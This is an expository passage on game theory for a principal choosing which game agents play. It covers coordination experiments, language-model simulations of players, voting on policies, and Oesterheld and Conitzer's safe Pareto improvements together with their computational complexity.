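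Neither criterion chooses between the two pure equilibria of Chicken. Each is better for one player and worse for the other, so neither payoff-dominates. A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 3, so the products of the players' losses are also equal. That leaves the argument from symmetry, which supports the mixed equilibrium and therefore the sure 5.

### How people play coordination games

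*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments on whether people play the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the only obstacle is uncertainty about what the others will do. Students in groups each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round, the students usually learned only the lowest effort.

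Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever that effort is. Each student earns $1.30 per round if everyone chooses 7, and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Everyone choosing 7 is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and as Crawford notes, people don't need game theory to see that it is the best result for all of them. But a student who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

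In groups of 14 to 16, the students nevertheless ended up near the worst equilibrium. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The researchers then removed the cost of effort, so that a student could never lose by choosing 7. In the first round without the cost, 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. This suggests that the students had understood the game all along. But when the cost came back, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

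When pairs of students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Under the same payment rule, efforts drifted without a clear trend when partners changed every round.

Group size matters so much because choosing high effort requires more confidence in each other player as the group grows. If the only options are efforts 7 and 1, choosing 7 gives a higher expected payoff when the probability that everybody else chooses 7 is above one half. In a pair, that requires being more than 50% confident in one person. In a group of 16, if the others choose independently, it requires being more than 95% confident in each of the other fifteen. Crawford makes a similar point about how such groups change over time. If everyone in a large group chooses high effort and one person switches to low effort, low effort becomes the better choice for everybody else. Di Girolamo (2015)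 also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

If a principal had to choose between this game and a sure $1 per round for each student, it should choose the game for fixed pairs and the dollar for large groups. It would have chosen the game in both cases if it had relied on payoff dominance, and the dollar in both if it had assumed the worst equilibrium.

In a related experiment, a principal could have predicted the equilibrium quite well after watching one round, but could hardly have predicted it from the payoff table. Groups of nine were paid according to the median effort instead of the lowest, so one cautious person could no longer reduce everyone's pay. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within five or ten rounds on the equilibrium given by the median of its first round. These first medians differed considerably between versions of the game.

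The players' willingness to pay for a game may also help to predict how they will play it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) studied people who had to buy the right to play a coordination game. Somebody who pays $1 for a game that might end with $0.70 each presumably expects a better outcome than that. The other players see the price, so they have reason to expect the same. The price can therefore also change how people play.

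### Predicting play with language models

The coordination experiments cover only a few games, but a principal often has to choose among games that nobody has played. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to predict play in such games by having a language model simulate the players.

Manning and Horton started from a game in which two people each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Each player has to guess how far ahead the other is thinking. They gave the language model GPT-4o ten different prompts describing people who reason about their opponents to different degrees. They then chose the mix of prompts that best matched the human choices in the original experiment, of which there were fewer than 200.

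To test these simulated players, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the conditions for getting it, which gave them 883,320 games. In some games only one player can win the bonus, while in others both can, for instance by choosing the same number. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play once each, about three per game. The simulated players had been ready months earlier, and 100 of them played each game.

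One of the rival predictions came from a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure, which picks a single equilibrium for each game. This choice was often necessary because only 467 of the 1,487 games for which the calculation worked had a single symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players behave the same way), and one game had 10,051. Since people sometimes take actions that an equilibrium rules out, Manning and Horton assumed that players follow the prediction 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. They made the same adjustment for the simulated players.

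The next table shows the geometric average of how much more probability the simulated players gave to the choices people made. The cognitive hierarchy model is an established model of human play in which some people choose at random and others respond to people who think less far ahead than they do.

| Rival prediction | Advantage of the simulated players |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special prompts | 1.54 times |
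| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Selected equilibria | 1.38 times |
| All actions equally likely | 1.22 times |

In the last two rows, the simulated players have a smaller advantage over random guessing than over the selected equilibria, so random guessing predicted people better than the equilibria did, by a factor of about 1.13. A principal who used the selected equilibria to choose among these games would have relied on predictions less accurate than random guesses.

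This result is about people who play an unfamiliar game once. The students in the effort experiments also started with widely scattered choices, and many of their groups reached an equilibrium only after several rounds. An equilibrium may therefore be a reasonable prediction for a marketplace that runs for years but a poor one for a single negotiation. The selected equilibria were also often pure, so they did very badly whenever people chose something else.

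The simulated players were also far from perfect. Only 24% of people chose the simulation's top prediction, although 53% chose one of its top three. The simulation clearly beat random guessing under only 7 of the 11 bonus rules. Manning and Horton scored predictions of individual choices, while a principal needs to know which of two games will have the better outcome. In Chicken, for example, a simulation could correctly predict how often both players insist even if it was wrong about who does. But small errors about each player could also put the principal on the wrong side of the one-sixth threshold.

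### When the players vote on the game

All of these methods assume that the principal tries to work out how behaviour will differ between the games. Players who choose the game themselves may not try to do this, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

Suppose that Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can vote to introduce a fine of 3 for defecting.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
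|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

With the fine, cooperating strictly dominates defecting, so each player will get 3 instead of 1, and both should vote for the fine. But if Alice assumes that she and Bob will go on defecting, she expects the fine to reduce her payoff from 1 to −2. The fine doesn't raise her payoff in any cell of the table. It benefits her only because it moves both players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

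Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, found this mistake in a laboratory experiment. Most participants voted against policies that imposed direct costs but would have helped them out of a social dilemma, which is a situation like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants also supported policies that offered direct benefits but created a dilemma and left everyone worse off. They systematically underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and these mistaken beliefs affected how they voted.

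One response is to correct the voters' beliefs. Another is to design the new game so that they will vote for it even if their beliefs are wrong. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) tested the second approach in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*. Participants voted between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have made the group better off. When the reform was a tax on harmful behaviour, 27.5% supported it. Support rose to 41.7% when the reform combined the tax with "priority incentives", and to 70% when it used priority incentives alone.

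These incentives change what people would get in outcomes that shouldn't occur once everyone has adjusted to the reform. Voters who predict behaviour correctly have little reason to care about those outcomes, but voters who expect everyone to carry on as before think they will occur, so the incentives make the reform attractive to them too. Most of the increase came from participants with biased beliefs, as one would expect if they had opposed the tax because they misjudged how others would respond, though some of it could reflect a dislike of taxes.

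## Comparing games by how their outcomes correspond

A principal can sometimes rank two games without predicting how agents will play either. Suppose it can let Alice and Bob play Chicken or a bonus game, which is Chicken with 1 added to each player's payoff in every outcome.

| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| **Alice insists** | 10, 4 | 1, 1 |

Comparing equilibria doesn't settle whether the principal should choose Chicken or the bonus game, which adds 1 to both players' payoffs in every cell. Alice gets 9, 3 or an average of 4.5 in the equilibria of Chicken, and 10, 4 or an average of 5.5 in those of the bonus game. If the players would reach Alice's favourite equilibrium in Chicken but Bob's favourite in the bonus game, Alice would get 5 less in the bonus game. But it is hard to see why the bonus would change who gives way. If the principal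 assumes that it wouldn't, the principal can choose the bonus game to benefit both players without knowing who will give way.

### Correspondences and safe improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this kind of reasoning into a general method based on *outcome correspondences*, which are claims about how play in one game relates to play in another. For two games *G* and *H*, a correspondence Φ assigns to every outcome *a* of *G* a set Φ(*a*) of outcomes of *H*. The claim *G* ∼Φ *H* means that if *G* would end in *a*, then *H* would end in one of the outcomes in Φ(*a*).

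For Chicken and the bonus game, Φ(*a*) contains only the outcome in the same cell as *a*. The claim is vaguer when Φ(*a*) contains several outcomes. If Φ(*a*) is empty, *G* cannot end in *a*, because *H* must end in some outcome.

The trivial correspondence assigns all the outcomes of *H* to every outcome of *G*. It holds between any two games, because *H* must end in one of its own outcomes. It is occasionally useful. For example, a game that guarantees each player 9 is at least as good for both as any outcome of Chicken, so a principal can prefer that game to Chicken without assuming anything about how the agents play.

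In most cases the principal does need assumptions. It lists the correspondences it is willing to believe, then considers every scenario that fits them. A scenario gives each available game the outcome in which it would end if the principal chose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer then define the central concept roughly as follows:

> *H* is a *safe improvement* on *G* if, in every scenario that fits the assumed correspondences, the outcome of *H* is at least as good as the outcome of *G* by the principal's ordering.

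The improvement is *strict* if the outcome of *H* is better in every such scenario. If the principal uses the Pareto ordering, *H* is a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI. Other papers define strictness more loosely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, for example, require only that at least one possible outcome gets strictly better. Doubling all the payoffs in Chicken meets their definition but not the stricter one, because two players who both insist get 0 either way.

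In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that *H* is an SPI on *G* exactly when there is an *improving* correspondence from *G* to *H*, meaning one in which every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good for every player as *a*. If such a correspondence holds, *H* always ends at least as well as *G* would have. For the converse, suppose *H* is an SPI on *G*, and let Φ(*a*) contain every outcome of *H* that is at least as good for every player as *a*. This correspondence is improving by construction, and it holds because *H* always ends at least as well as *G*. The same argument works for any other ordering of outcomes.

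The converse nearly restates the definition, but the theorem is still useful in practice. A principal can show that one game is safely better than another just by finding correspondences it can defend and combining them.

### Dominated actions and isomorphic games

Assumption 1 is that agents never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. The correspondence from the original game to the smaller one maps any outcome that involves a removed action to the empty set, and every other outcome to itself.

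Assumption 1 is a little stronger than assuming that agents avoid dominated actions. It also rules out agents who never play a dominated action but are drawn to another action because it looks good next to the dominated one.

A principal can apply the assumption repeatedly, as in iterated elimination. The assumption also supports the earlier choice of a sure 2 over the Prisoner's Dilemma. Elimination leaves only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the trivial correspondence links that outcome to the sure 2, which is therefore a strict SPI.

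The assumption is plausible only if the agents play the game once and can't make binding promises or delegate the decision again. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent may well cooperate in one round so that the other agent cooperates in the next.

Assumption 2 is that agents play isomorphic games in the same way, provided the games contain no dominated actions. Two games are *isomorphic* if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the actions and replacing each payoff *x* with *mx* + *b*, where *m* is positive. Both *m* and *b* may differ between players.

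Such a change doesn't affect any comparison that a player's decision depends on. If Alice prefers insisting when she thinks Bob will insist with probability 0.3, she still prefers it after we double all her payoffs and add 4. Isomorphic games therefore have the same equilibria, including the mixed ones, up to the names of the actions. Assumption 2 requires only that the choice, whatever it is, carries over from one game to the other. Harsanyi and Selten discussed a similar requirement for their theory of equilibrium selection.

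Some games are isomorphic in several ways. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, we can rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, and the result is the same game. If agents had to follow every isomorphism, an agent who plays rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) therefore assumed only that play follows at least one isomorphism.

The principal usually doesn't need to know which isomorphism applies. Any isomorphism must match a player's lowest payoff in one game with her lowest in the other, and her highest with her highest. These two matches determine *m* and *b*, so if one isomorphism makes every outcome at least as good for everyone, they all do.

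The 2025 version of the assumption is weaker for such games, because different players' actions may follow different isomorphisms. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and the principal can add 0.5 to every payoff. Under the 2022 version, players who would have matched without the bonus also match with it, so the bonus is an SPI. Under the 2025 version, one of them might switch sides, and each would then get 0.5 instead of 1. Chicken has only one isomorphism to each of the variants below, so the two versions have the same implications for it.

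### A larger Chicken and a better one

The main example in the 2025 paper combines both assumptions, and the following derivation has the same structure. Suppose Alice has a third action in Chicken. She can yield and also forfeit 1 unit of payoff, which nobody receives.

| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **Alice insists** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice pays the forfeit** | 5, 6 | 2, 9 |

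The principal can let the players play this game or another one, in which each can wait or go.

| | Bob waits | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 16, 16 | 10, 22 |
| **Alice goes** | 22, 10 | 4, 4 |

1. Yielding gives Alice 1 more than paying the forfeit, whatever Bob does, so it strictly dominates the forfeit. By Assumption 1, the players would play the larger game just as they would play ordinary Chicken.
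2. Ordinary Chicken has no dominated actions. Replacing each payoff *x* with 2*x* + 4 turns 0, 3, 6 and 9 into 4, 10, 16 and 22, which are the payoffs of the new game with waiting in place of yielding and going in place of insisting. By Assumption 2, a player who would yield in Chicken would wait in the new game, and one who would insist would go.
3. Together, these two correspondences link the larger game to the new one.

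| The larger game would end with | The new game would end with | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yielding | Both waiting | 6 → 16 | 6 → 16 |
| Alice yielding, Bob insisting | Alice waiting, Bob going | 3 → 10 | 9 → 22 |
| Alice insisting, Bob yielding | Alice going, Bob waiting | 9 → 22 | 3 → 10 |
| Both insisting | Both going | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| Alice paying the forfeit | (cannot happen) | | |

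Every possible outcome improves for both players, so the new game is a strict SPI on the larger one. The derivation doesn't require Alice and Bob to reach an equilibrium. If they always clash, they will clash in the new game too and get 4 each instead of nothing.

A principal who expected the players to play an equilibrium would make the same choice here, because even the worst equilibrium of the new game gives each player 10, more than the 9 from the best equilibrium of Chicken. The bonus game is a better example of what the method adds. Its equilibria overlap with those of Chicken, but Assumption 2 rules out the scenarios in which the players switch from one equilibrium to the other.

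In general, an isomorphism makes a player safely better off if *mx* + *b* is at least *x* for every payoff *x* that she can get once the dominated actions are gone. Checking her lowest and highest payoffs is enough. In Chicken, for instance, halving all payoffs and adding 5 meets this condition, because 0 becomes 5 and 9 becomes 9.5, but halving them and adding 3 does not, because 9 becomes 7.5.

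### An improvement that one player would refuse

Because *m* and *b* can differ between players, a safe improvement for one principal may make one of the players worse off. Suppose the principal replaces each of Alice's payoffs in Chicken with 2*x* + 4 and each of Bob's with *x*/2 − 1.

| | Bob waits | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 16, 2 | 10, 3.5 |
| **Alice goes** | 22, 0.5 | 4, −1 |

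The resulting game is still isomorphic to Chicken. Alice gains as much as before. The total rises from 12 to 18 if both players would have yielded, from 12 to 13.5 or 22.5 if one would have insisted, and from 0 to 3 if both would have insisted. The game is therefore a strict safe improvement for Alice's friend and for a principal who cares about the total. But Bob loses in every outcome, so neither game is better by the Pareto ordering.

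If Bob can refuse to play, the comparison may no longer apply, because it assumes that both players play whichever game the principal chooses. If he has an alternative worth 4, he will leave, since the game never gives him more than 3.5. If his alternative is worth 3, he should stay only if he is at least 89% sure that Alice will wait. Alice can work this out too, so when she sees him stay, she has reason to think that he plans to go, which she couldn't have inferred in Chicken. Bob's option to leave can therefore change how they both play even if he never uses it.

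The comparison can also fail if the numbers are only amounts of money. Suppose the players dislike inequality as in the Fehr–Schmidt model. If each amount *x* becomes 2*x* + 4 for both players, the gaps between their amounts double, so a player's utility *U* becomes 2*U* + 4 and the games remain isomorphic. If Bob's amounts instead become *x*/2 − 1 while Alice's still become 2*x* + 4, the games are no longer isomorphic. When Alice goes, Bob can wait and get 0.5 to her 22, or go and get −1 to her 4. He prefers to go if −1 − 5*α* is more than 0.5 − 21.5*α*, which is true when *α* is above 1/11. He also prefers to go when Alice waits, so going strictly dominates waiting for him. Nunnari and Pozzi's average *α* is 0.467, far above 1/11. With their average values, either player might give way in the original Chicken, but Bob never would in the new game.

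### Two further assumptions

Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's Assumption 3, agents play a pure Nash equilibrium if the game has one. The assumption is a correspondence from a game to itself that maps each pure equilibrium to itself and every other outcome to the empty set. Correspondences relate definite outcomes, so they cannot directly express that players randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer include the assumption mainly as an illustration and find it questionable for games with several equilibria.

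Adding this assumption lets some principals rank Chicken against the sure 5, which Assumptions 1 and 2 don't.

| Goal | Chicken, if play is a pure equilibrium | The sure 5 | Safely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 12 | 10 | Chicken |
| **Lower payoff** | 3 | 5 | The sure 5 |
| **Alice's payoff** | 9 or 3 | 5 | Neither |
| **Both players' payoffs (Pareto)** | 9, 3 or 3, 9 | 5, 5 | Neither |

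The first ranking relies on the prediction that Alice and Bob never clash, and it reverses if they clash more than one time in six.

Assumption 4 covers pairs of games that are similar but not isomorphic. Here are two versions of the Stag Hunt, in which "high" means hunting the stag and "low" means playing it safe.

| First game | Player 2 high | Player 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 high** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
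| **Player 1 low** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| Second game | Player 2 high | Player 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 high** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 low** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

In each game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose high and also for both to choose low, and both players prefer the high equilibrium. The payoffs from playing high are at least as large in the second game as in the first, and the payoffs from playing low are no larger. For example, Player 1 gets 1 more from playing high in the second game, whatever Player 2 does. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that every change makes playing high more attractive, so a player who would play high in the first game would also play high in the second. A player who would play low in the first game might play either in the second. Assumption 4 extends this to all pairs of two-player, two-action games that differ in the same way.

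| The first game would end with | The second game could end with |
|---|---|
| High, high (8, 8) | High, high (9, 8) |
| High, low (0, 4) | High, high (9, 8) or high, low (1, 3) |
| Low, high (4, 0) | High, high (9, 8) or low, high (4, 1) |
| Low, low (7, 7) | Any of the four outcomes |

This correspondence alone doesn't make the second game a safe improvement. Suppose both players would have played low in the first game and received 7 each. In the second game, Player 1 alone might switch to playing high because of the better payoffs, and the players would get 1 and 3. Making cooperation more attractive can therefore leave both players worse off.

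Assumption 3 removes the mismatched outcomes from both games. Then (8, 8) becomes (9, 8), while (7, 7) either stays the same or becomes (9, 8). Under both assumptions, the second game is an SPI on the first, though not a strict one.

In the effort experiments described earlier, most students chose the highest effort once it cost them nothing, which suggests that Assumption 4 is right about the direction in which people move. But their first choices were scattered, so Assumption 3 may not rule out mismatches when agents play only once.

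### Focal points

Under Assumption 2, only a game's payoffs matter, but people often coordinate on other features. Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out because of such features a *focal point*. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow bridge, and a sign gives priority to traffic from Alice's side. The principal can send them to a second bridge, where every payoff is 1 higher but the sign gives priority to Bob's side. The games are isomorphic, yet Alice would probably get 9 at the first bridge and 4 at the second.

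In their 2022 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. Assumption 2 then either doesn't apply to the two bridges or requires the principal to translate the signs along with the actions. In the paper, they leave context out of the formal theory and assume that none of it affects the agents' decisions.

This seems a fair reply, but it requires the principal to know which features the agents respond to, and every feature that matters reduces the number of games the principal can compare. With people, the principal can often guess that names, customs and road signs matter. Guessing is harder with language models, which may respond differently to two descriptions that look equivalent to the principal.

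The principal can also use context to infer how outcomes correspond. If both signs favour Alice's side, the principal can assume that whoever goes first at one bridge also goes first at the other, even if the payoffs are not isomorphic. The general definition allows such assumptions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention focal points as a possible reason to believe in correspondences that the payoffs alone don't imply.

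### Why weak dominance doesn't work

A principal could compare more games if it could also remove *weakly* dominated actions. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. But assuming that weakly dominated actions can be removed leads to a contradiction, as the following game shows.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
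| **Alice plays middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we remove top first, right weakly dominates left for Bob, so he never plays left. If we instead remove bottom first, left weakly dominates right, so he never plays right. These conclusions can't both hold, because Bob has to play something.

Strict dominance doesn't have this problem, because the same actions remain whatever the order of removal. Neither do some other forms of dominance, such as removing actions that are strictly worse than some random mixture of other actions. The principal could also assume that duplicate actions don't matter. Suppose Alice can insist by honking or by flashing her lights, with the same payoffs for everyone. Neither action is dominated, and a game with three actions for Alice can't be isomorphic to Chicken, so the principal can't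 use Assumptions 1 and 2 to compare this game with Chicken. It could compare them if it also assumed that duplicates can be merged.

### The book of games

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that Assumptions 1 and 2 don't lead to a contradiction, even if weak dominance does. They support this by describing agents who satisfy both assumptions.

Each agent has a book with one game on every page. These games have no strictly dominated actions, and every game without such actions is isomorphic to exactly one of them. Each page also gives a recommended action for the book's owner. To play a game, the agent removes the dominated actions, finds the page with the isomorphic game and translates the recommended action back into the original game. If several translations are possible, all agents use the same fixed rule to choose between them.

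A game and its reduced version lead to the same page, so these agents satisfy Assumption 1. Isomorphic games without dominated actions also lead to the same page, so the agents satisfy Assumption 2.

The safe improvements derived above hold even if the agents are bad at coordinating. The agents' books list the same games but may contain different advice. If Alice's and Bob's books both recommend insisting in Chicken, Alice and Bob will clash in every game isomorphic to it. The example shows only that such agents are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether actual agents resemble them.

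### When agents randomise

The book recommends one definite action per page, which Oesterheld and Conitzer admit is implausible for games such as Rock–Paper–Scissors. They suggest imagining that the printer chose the actions at random and that, if the agents use a page more than once, it holds a sequence of actions. An agent would then follow the same random draw in any two isomorphic games.

Real agents may make a new draw in whichever game they play, so the chosen game is no longer guaranteed to end at least as well as the other would have. Suppose Alice and Bob each insist half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, both in Chicken and in the bonus game. Alice averages 5.5 in the bonus game and 4.5 in Chicken. But if the draws in the two games are independent, she has a 3/8 chance of doing worse in the bonus game than she would have done in Chicken. For example, she might get 4 where she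 would have got 9. With the payoffs raised by 2*x* + 4, the chance is 1/8.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the agents randomise with the same probabilities in both games. Each outcome of Chicken then has the same probability as its improved counterpart, so Alice is at least as likely to reach any given payoff in the bonus game as in Chicken. That should satisfy most principals, who have to judge the games before anyone plays them, but it may not be enough for a player who was promised that she would do no worse than in Chicken.

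### Choosing without probabilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the idea of a safe improvement applies *dominance*, a concept from decision theory. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Here the principal's options are the games, and the states are the scenarios that fit its assumptions. In their 2022 paper, they call dominance the only widely accepted basis for such a comparison when the players have no probabilities.

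Chicken and the bonus game have four outcomes each, which makes 16 combinations. In only 7 of them do both players do at least as well in the bonus game as in Chicken. Assumption 2 leaves 4 combinations, all among those 7. A further assumption could only remove more combinations, so it might create new safe improvements but could never undo an existing one.

Dominance can mislead a decision-maker whose choice affects the state of the world. Comparing games by how their outcomes correspond could similarly mislead the principal if the agents infer something from its choice. For instance, if Alice thinks that Bob persuaded the principal to pick the bonus game, she may expect him to be more determined to get his way.

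A principal that acts only on dominance also ignores any probability estimates it has. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game resembling Chicken, with two pure equilibria that pay (4, 0) and (0, 4). If each occurs half the time, each player's expected payoff is 2, so a certain 3 for each would be better in expectation for both. But the certain 3 is not a safe improvement, because one player would otherwise have received 4. A principal that trusts its probability estimates should choose the certain 3 anyway.

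The method cannot rank many pairs of games. Suppose two players have two actions each, and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Two such games are practically never isomorphic, because each player has four payoffs and a rule *mx* + *b* can generally match only two of them. The principal therefore has to rely on the trivial correspondence and on removing dominated actions, which leaves a single outcome in three games out of four. With these tools, a principal who cares only about Alice can rank about 71% of random pairs, and one who uses the Pareto ordering can rank about 32%. Larger games are much harder to compare. With ten actions per player, fewer than 18% of random games contain a strictly dominated action, and the principal can rank hardly any pairs.

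However, few principals choose between random games. Most start from one game and look for a better version of it, which they can design to be isomorphic to the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose to judge methods for finding such versions by how often they produce an SPI on a randomly generated game.

Their analysis also explains why this can be impossible without outside resources. Suppose the new game can only use payoffs from the original game, or averages of them. If none of these is a strict Pareto improvement on a particular possible outcome of the original game, an SPI must leave that outcome's payoffs unchanged. In Chicken, this applies to the outcomes (9, 3) and (3, 9). But a rule *mx* + *b* that leaves both 3 and 9 unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so two players who both insist will still get nothing. To improve Chicken safely through an isomorphism, the principal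 must either add outside resources or make the agents play for something other than their own payoffs.

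## Computing whether one game safely improves on another

A principal can combine two or three correspondences by hand, as in the larger version of Chicken, but it needs a systematic method when there are ten games and assumptions about many of the pairs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method treats the comparison as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. In map colouring, for example, the variables are regions, the values are colours, and neighbouring regions must have different colours.

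In the principal's problem, each game is a variable whose possible values are its outcomes. A correspondence is a constraint that lists the permitted pairs of outcomes for two games. The games, their outcomes and these lists form a *binary constraint structure* ("binary" because each constraint concerns two games). A solution, which the previous section called a scenario, assigns each game an outcome so that every constraint is satisfied. The principal wants to know whether the new game ends at least as well as the current one in every solution, whereas most people who work on constraint problems want to find just one solution.

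### Rules for combining correspondences

Five rules allow the principal to derive new correspondences from those it has assumed:

- **Transitivity.** If *G* ∼Φ *H* and *H* ∼Ψ *K*, then *G* ∼Ψ∘Φ *K*, where Ψ∘Φ links an outcome of *G* to every outcome of *K* that it can reach through *H*.
- **Intersection.** If *G* ∼Φ *H* and *G* ∼Ξ *H*, then *G* ∼Φ∩Ξ *H*. Only pairs that both correspondences permit remain.
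- **Symmetry.** If *G* ∼Φ *H*, then the same pairs, read backwards, give a correspondence from *H* to *G*.
- **Reflexivity.** Every game ends in the same outcome as itself.
- **The trivial correspondence.** Any two games have the correspondence that permits all pairs.

Suppose Alice and Bob choose where to meet, and Alice's friend can change the available places. The friend trusts them to pick the same place but doesn't know which one. In the current game they can meet at a café, which is worth 2 to Alice, or in a park, which is worth 5. In the new game they can meet at a library (3), an outdoor pool (4) or a beach (6). The friend also has beliefs about a third game, in which they choose between a cinema and a free museum:

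1. If they would choose the park in the current game, they like being outdoors, so they would choose the pool or the beach in the new game.
2. If they would pay for the cinema, they would also pay for the café.
3. If they would choose the free museum, they would choose one of the free places in the new game, which are the library and the beach.

By symmetry, the second belief implies that if they would choose the park, they would choose the museum. By transitivity with the third belief, they would then choose the library or the beach in the new game. This isn't enough on its own, because Alice prefers the park to the library. The first belief isn't enough either, because she prefers the park to the pool. But the beach is the only place in both {library, beach} and {pool, beach}, and it is worth 6. If they would have chosen the café, any place in the new game is better for Alice. The new game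 is therefore a strict safe improvement for her friend.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper did not include the intersection rule. The paper needed only Assumptions 1 and 2 (about dominated actions and isomorphic games), in a version that links each outcome to at most one other, so there was less to gain from combining several vague correspondences.

### Repeating the rules

To apply the rules systematically, the principal starts with a list of permitted pairs of outcomes for every two games, using the trivial correspondence where it has no assumption. Then, for every set of three games, it checks each permitted pair of outcomes from two of the games and crosses out the pair if the third game has no outcome that is permitted with both. It repeats this until a full round crosses out no pairs.

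Kong, Li and Sioutis (2017), in *Exploring Directional Path-Consistency for Solving Constraint Networks*, write this step as a single update that combines transitivity and intersection. In the notation used here, it is

Φ(*G*,*K*) ← Φ(*G*,*K*) ∩ (Φ(*H*,*K*) ∘ Φ(*G*,*H*)),

where Φ(*G*,*K*) is the current correspondence from *G* to *K*. Computer scientists call the end result *path-consistent*.

The procedure must stop because every round except the last crosses out at least one pair. With *n* games of at most *m* outcomes each, there are at most *n*²*m*² pairs to cross out, even if we count each pair of games in both directions. Ten games with four outcomes each therefore need at most about 1,600 rounds. Each round checks 120 sets of three games, so the total is at most about 192,000 checks.

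With only ten games, a computer could also go through all 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations of outcomes. But with 30 games there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, while the bound for the repeated rules rises only to about 58 million checks.

When the procedure stops, the principal looks at the remaining pairs of outcomes, each with one outcome from the current game and one from the new game. If the new game's outcome is at least as good in every pair, the new game is a safe improvement, provided the assumptions are correct. If any pair fails this test, the new game might still be a safe improvement that the rules failed to detect.

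### What the rules can miss

With three games, the rules miss nothing because every remaining pair fits some outcome of the third game, but with four games they can miss something. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example from a 1974 paper by Ugo Montanari, which amounts to using three colours to colour four regions that all border one another, so that no two share a colour. This is impossible, but the rules apply to only three regions at a time. If one is red and another blue, the third can be green, so the rules never cross out anything.

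Rules that look at more regions at once would solve this example but not similar ones. With five regions and four colours, any four regions can have different colours, so the problem appears only when all five are considered together. In general, no set of rules that each combine a fixed number of correspondences can derive everything that follows from the correspondences.

*On Minimal Constraint Networks* (Gottlob, 2011) studies the lists that a perfect method would produce. For every two variables, they contain exactly the pairs of values that occur together in some solution. With these lists, the principal could compare any two games by looking at one list, whatever its ordering. But the lists are hard to compute, and even deciding whether they are empty is as hard as deciding that a constraint problem has no solution. Gottlob also proves that finding a complete solution can remain hard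 even with the lists, but a principal that only wants to compare two games doesn't need one.

### Why the general problem is hard

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is *co-NP-complete* if the principal can assume any correspondences it likes. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is one scenario that fits the assumptions but in which the new game's outcome is worse than the current game's, or the principal cannot rank the two. A problem in co-NP is co-NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

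The proof turns any binary constraint problem into a comparison of games. In map colouring with three colours, for example, each region becomes a game with four possible outcomes: the three colours and grey. Under the assumed correspondences, either all regions are grey or none are, and if none are, neighbours must have different colours. The current game's payoffs are (4, 0) if the regions have colours and (2, 1) if they are grey, while the new game's payoffs are always (3, 2).

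| Regions | Current game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| **Coloured, with different colours for neighbours** | 4, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **All grey** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Allowing grey keeps the assumptions consistent even if the map has no valid colouring. The new game is better for both players if the regions are grey, but worse for Player 1 if they have colours, so it is an SPI exactly when no valid colouring exists. A principal who could always decide quickly whether it is an SPI could therefore do the same for whether any given map has a valid colouring, which is known to be a hard problem.

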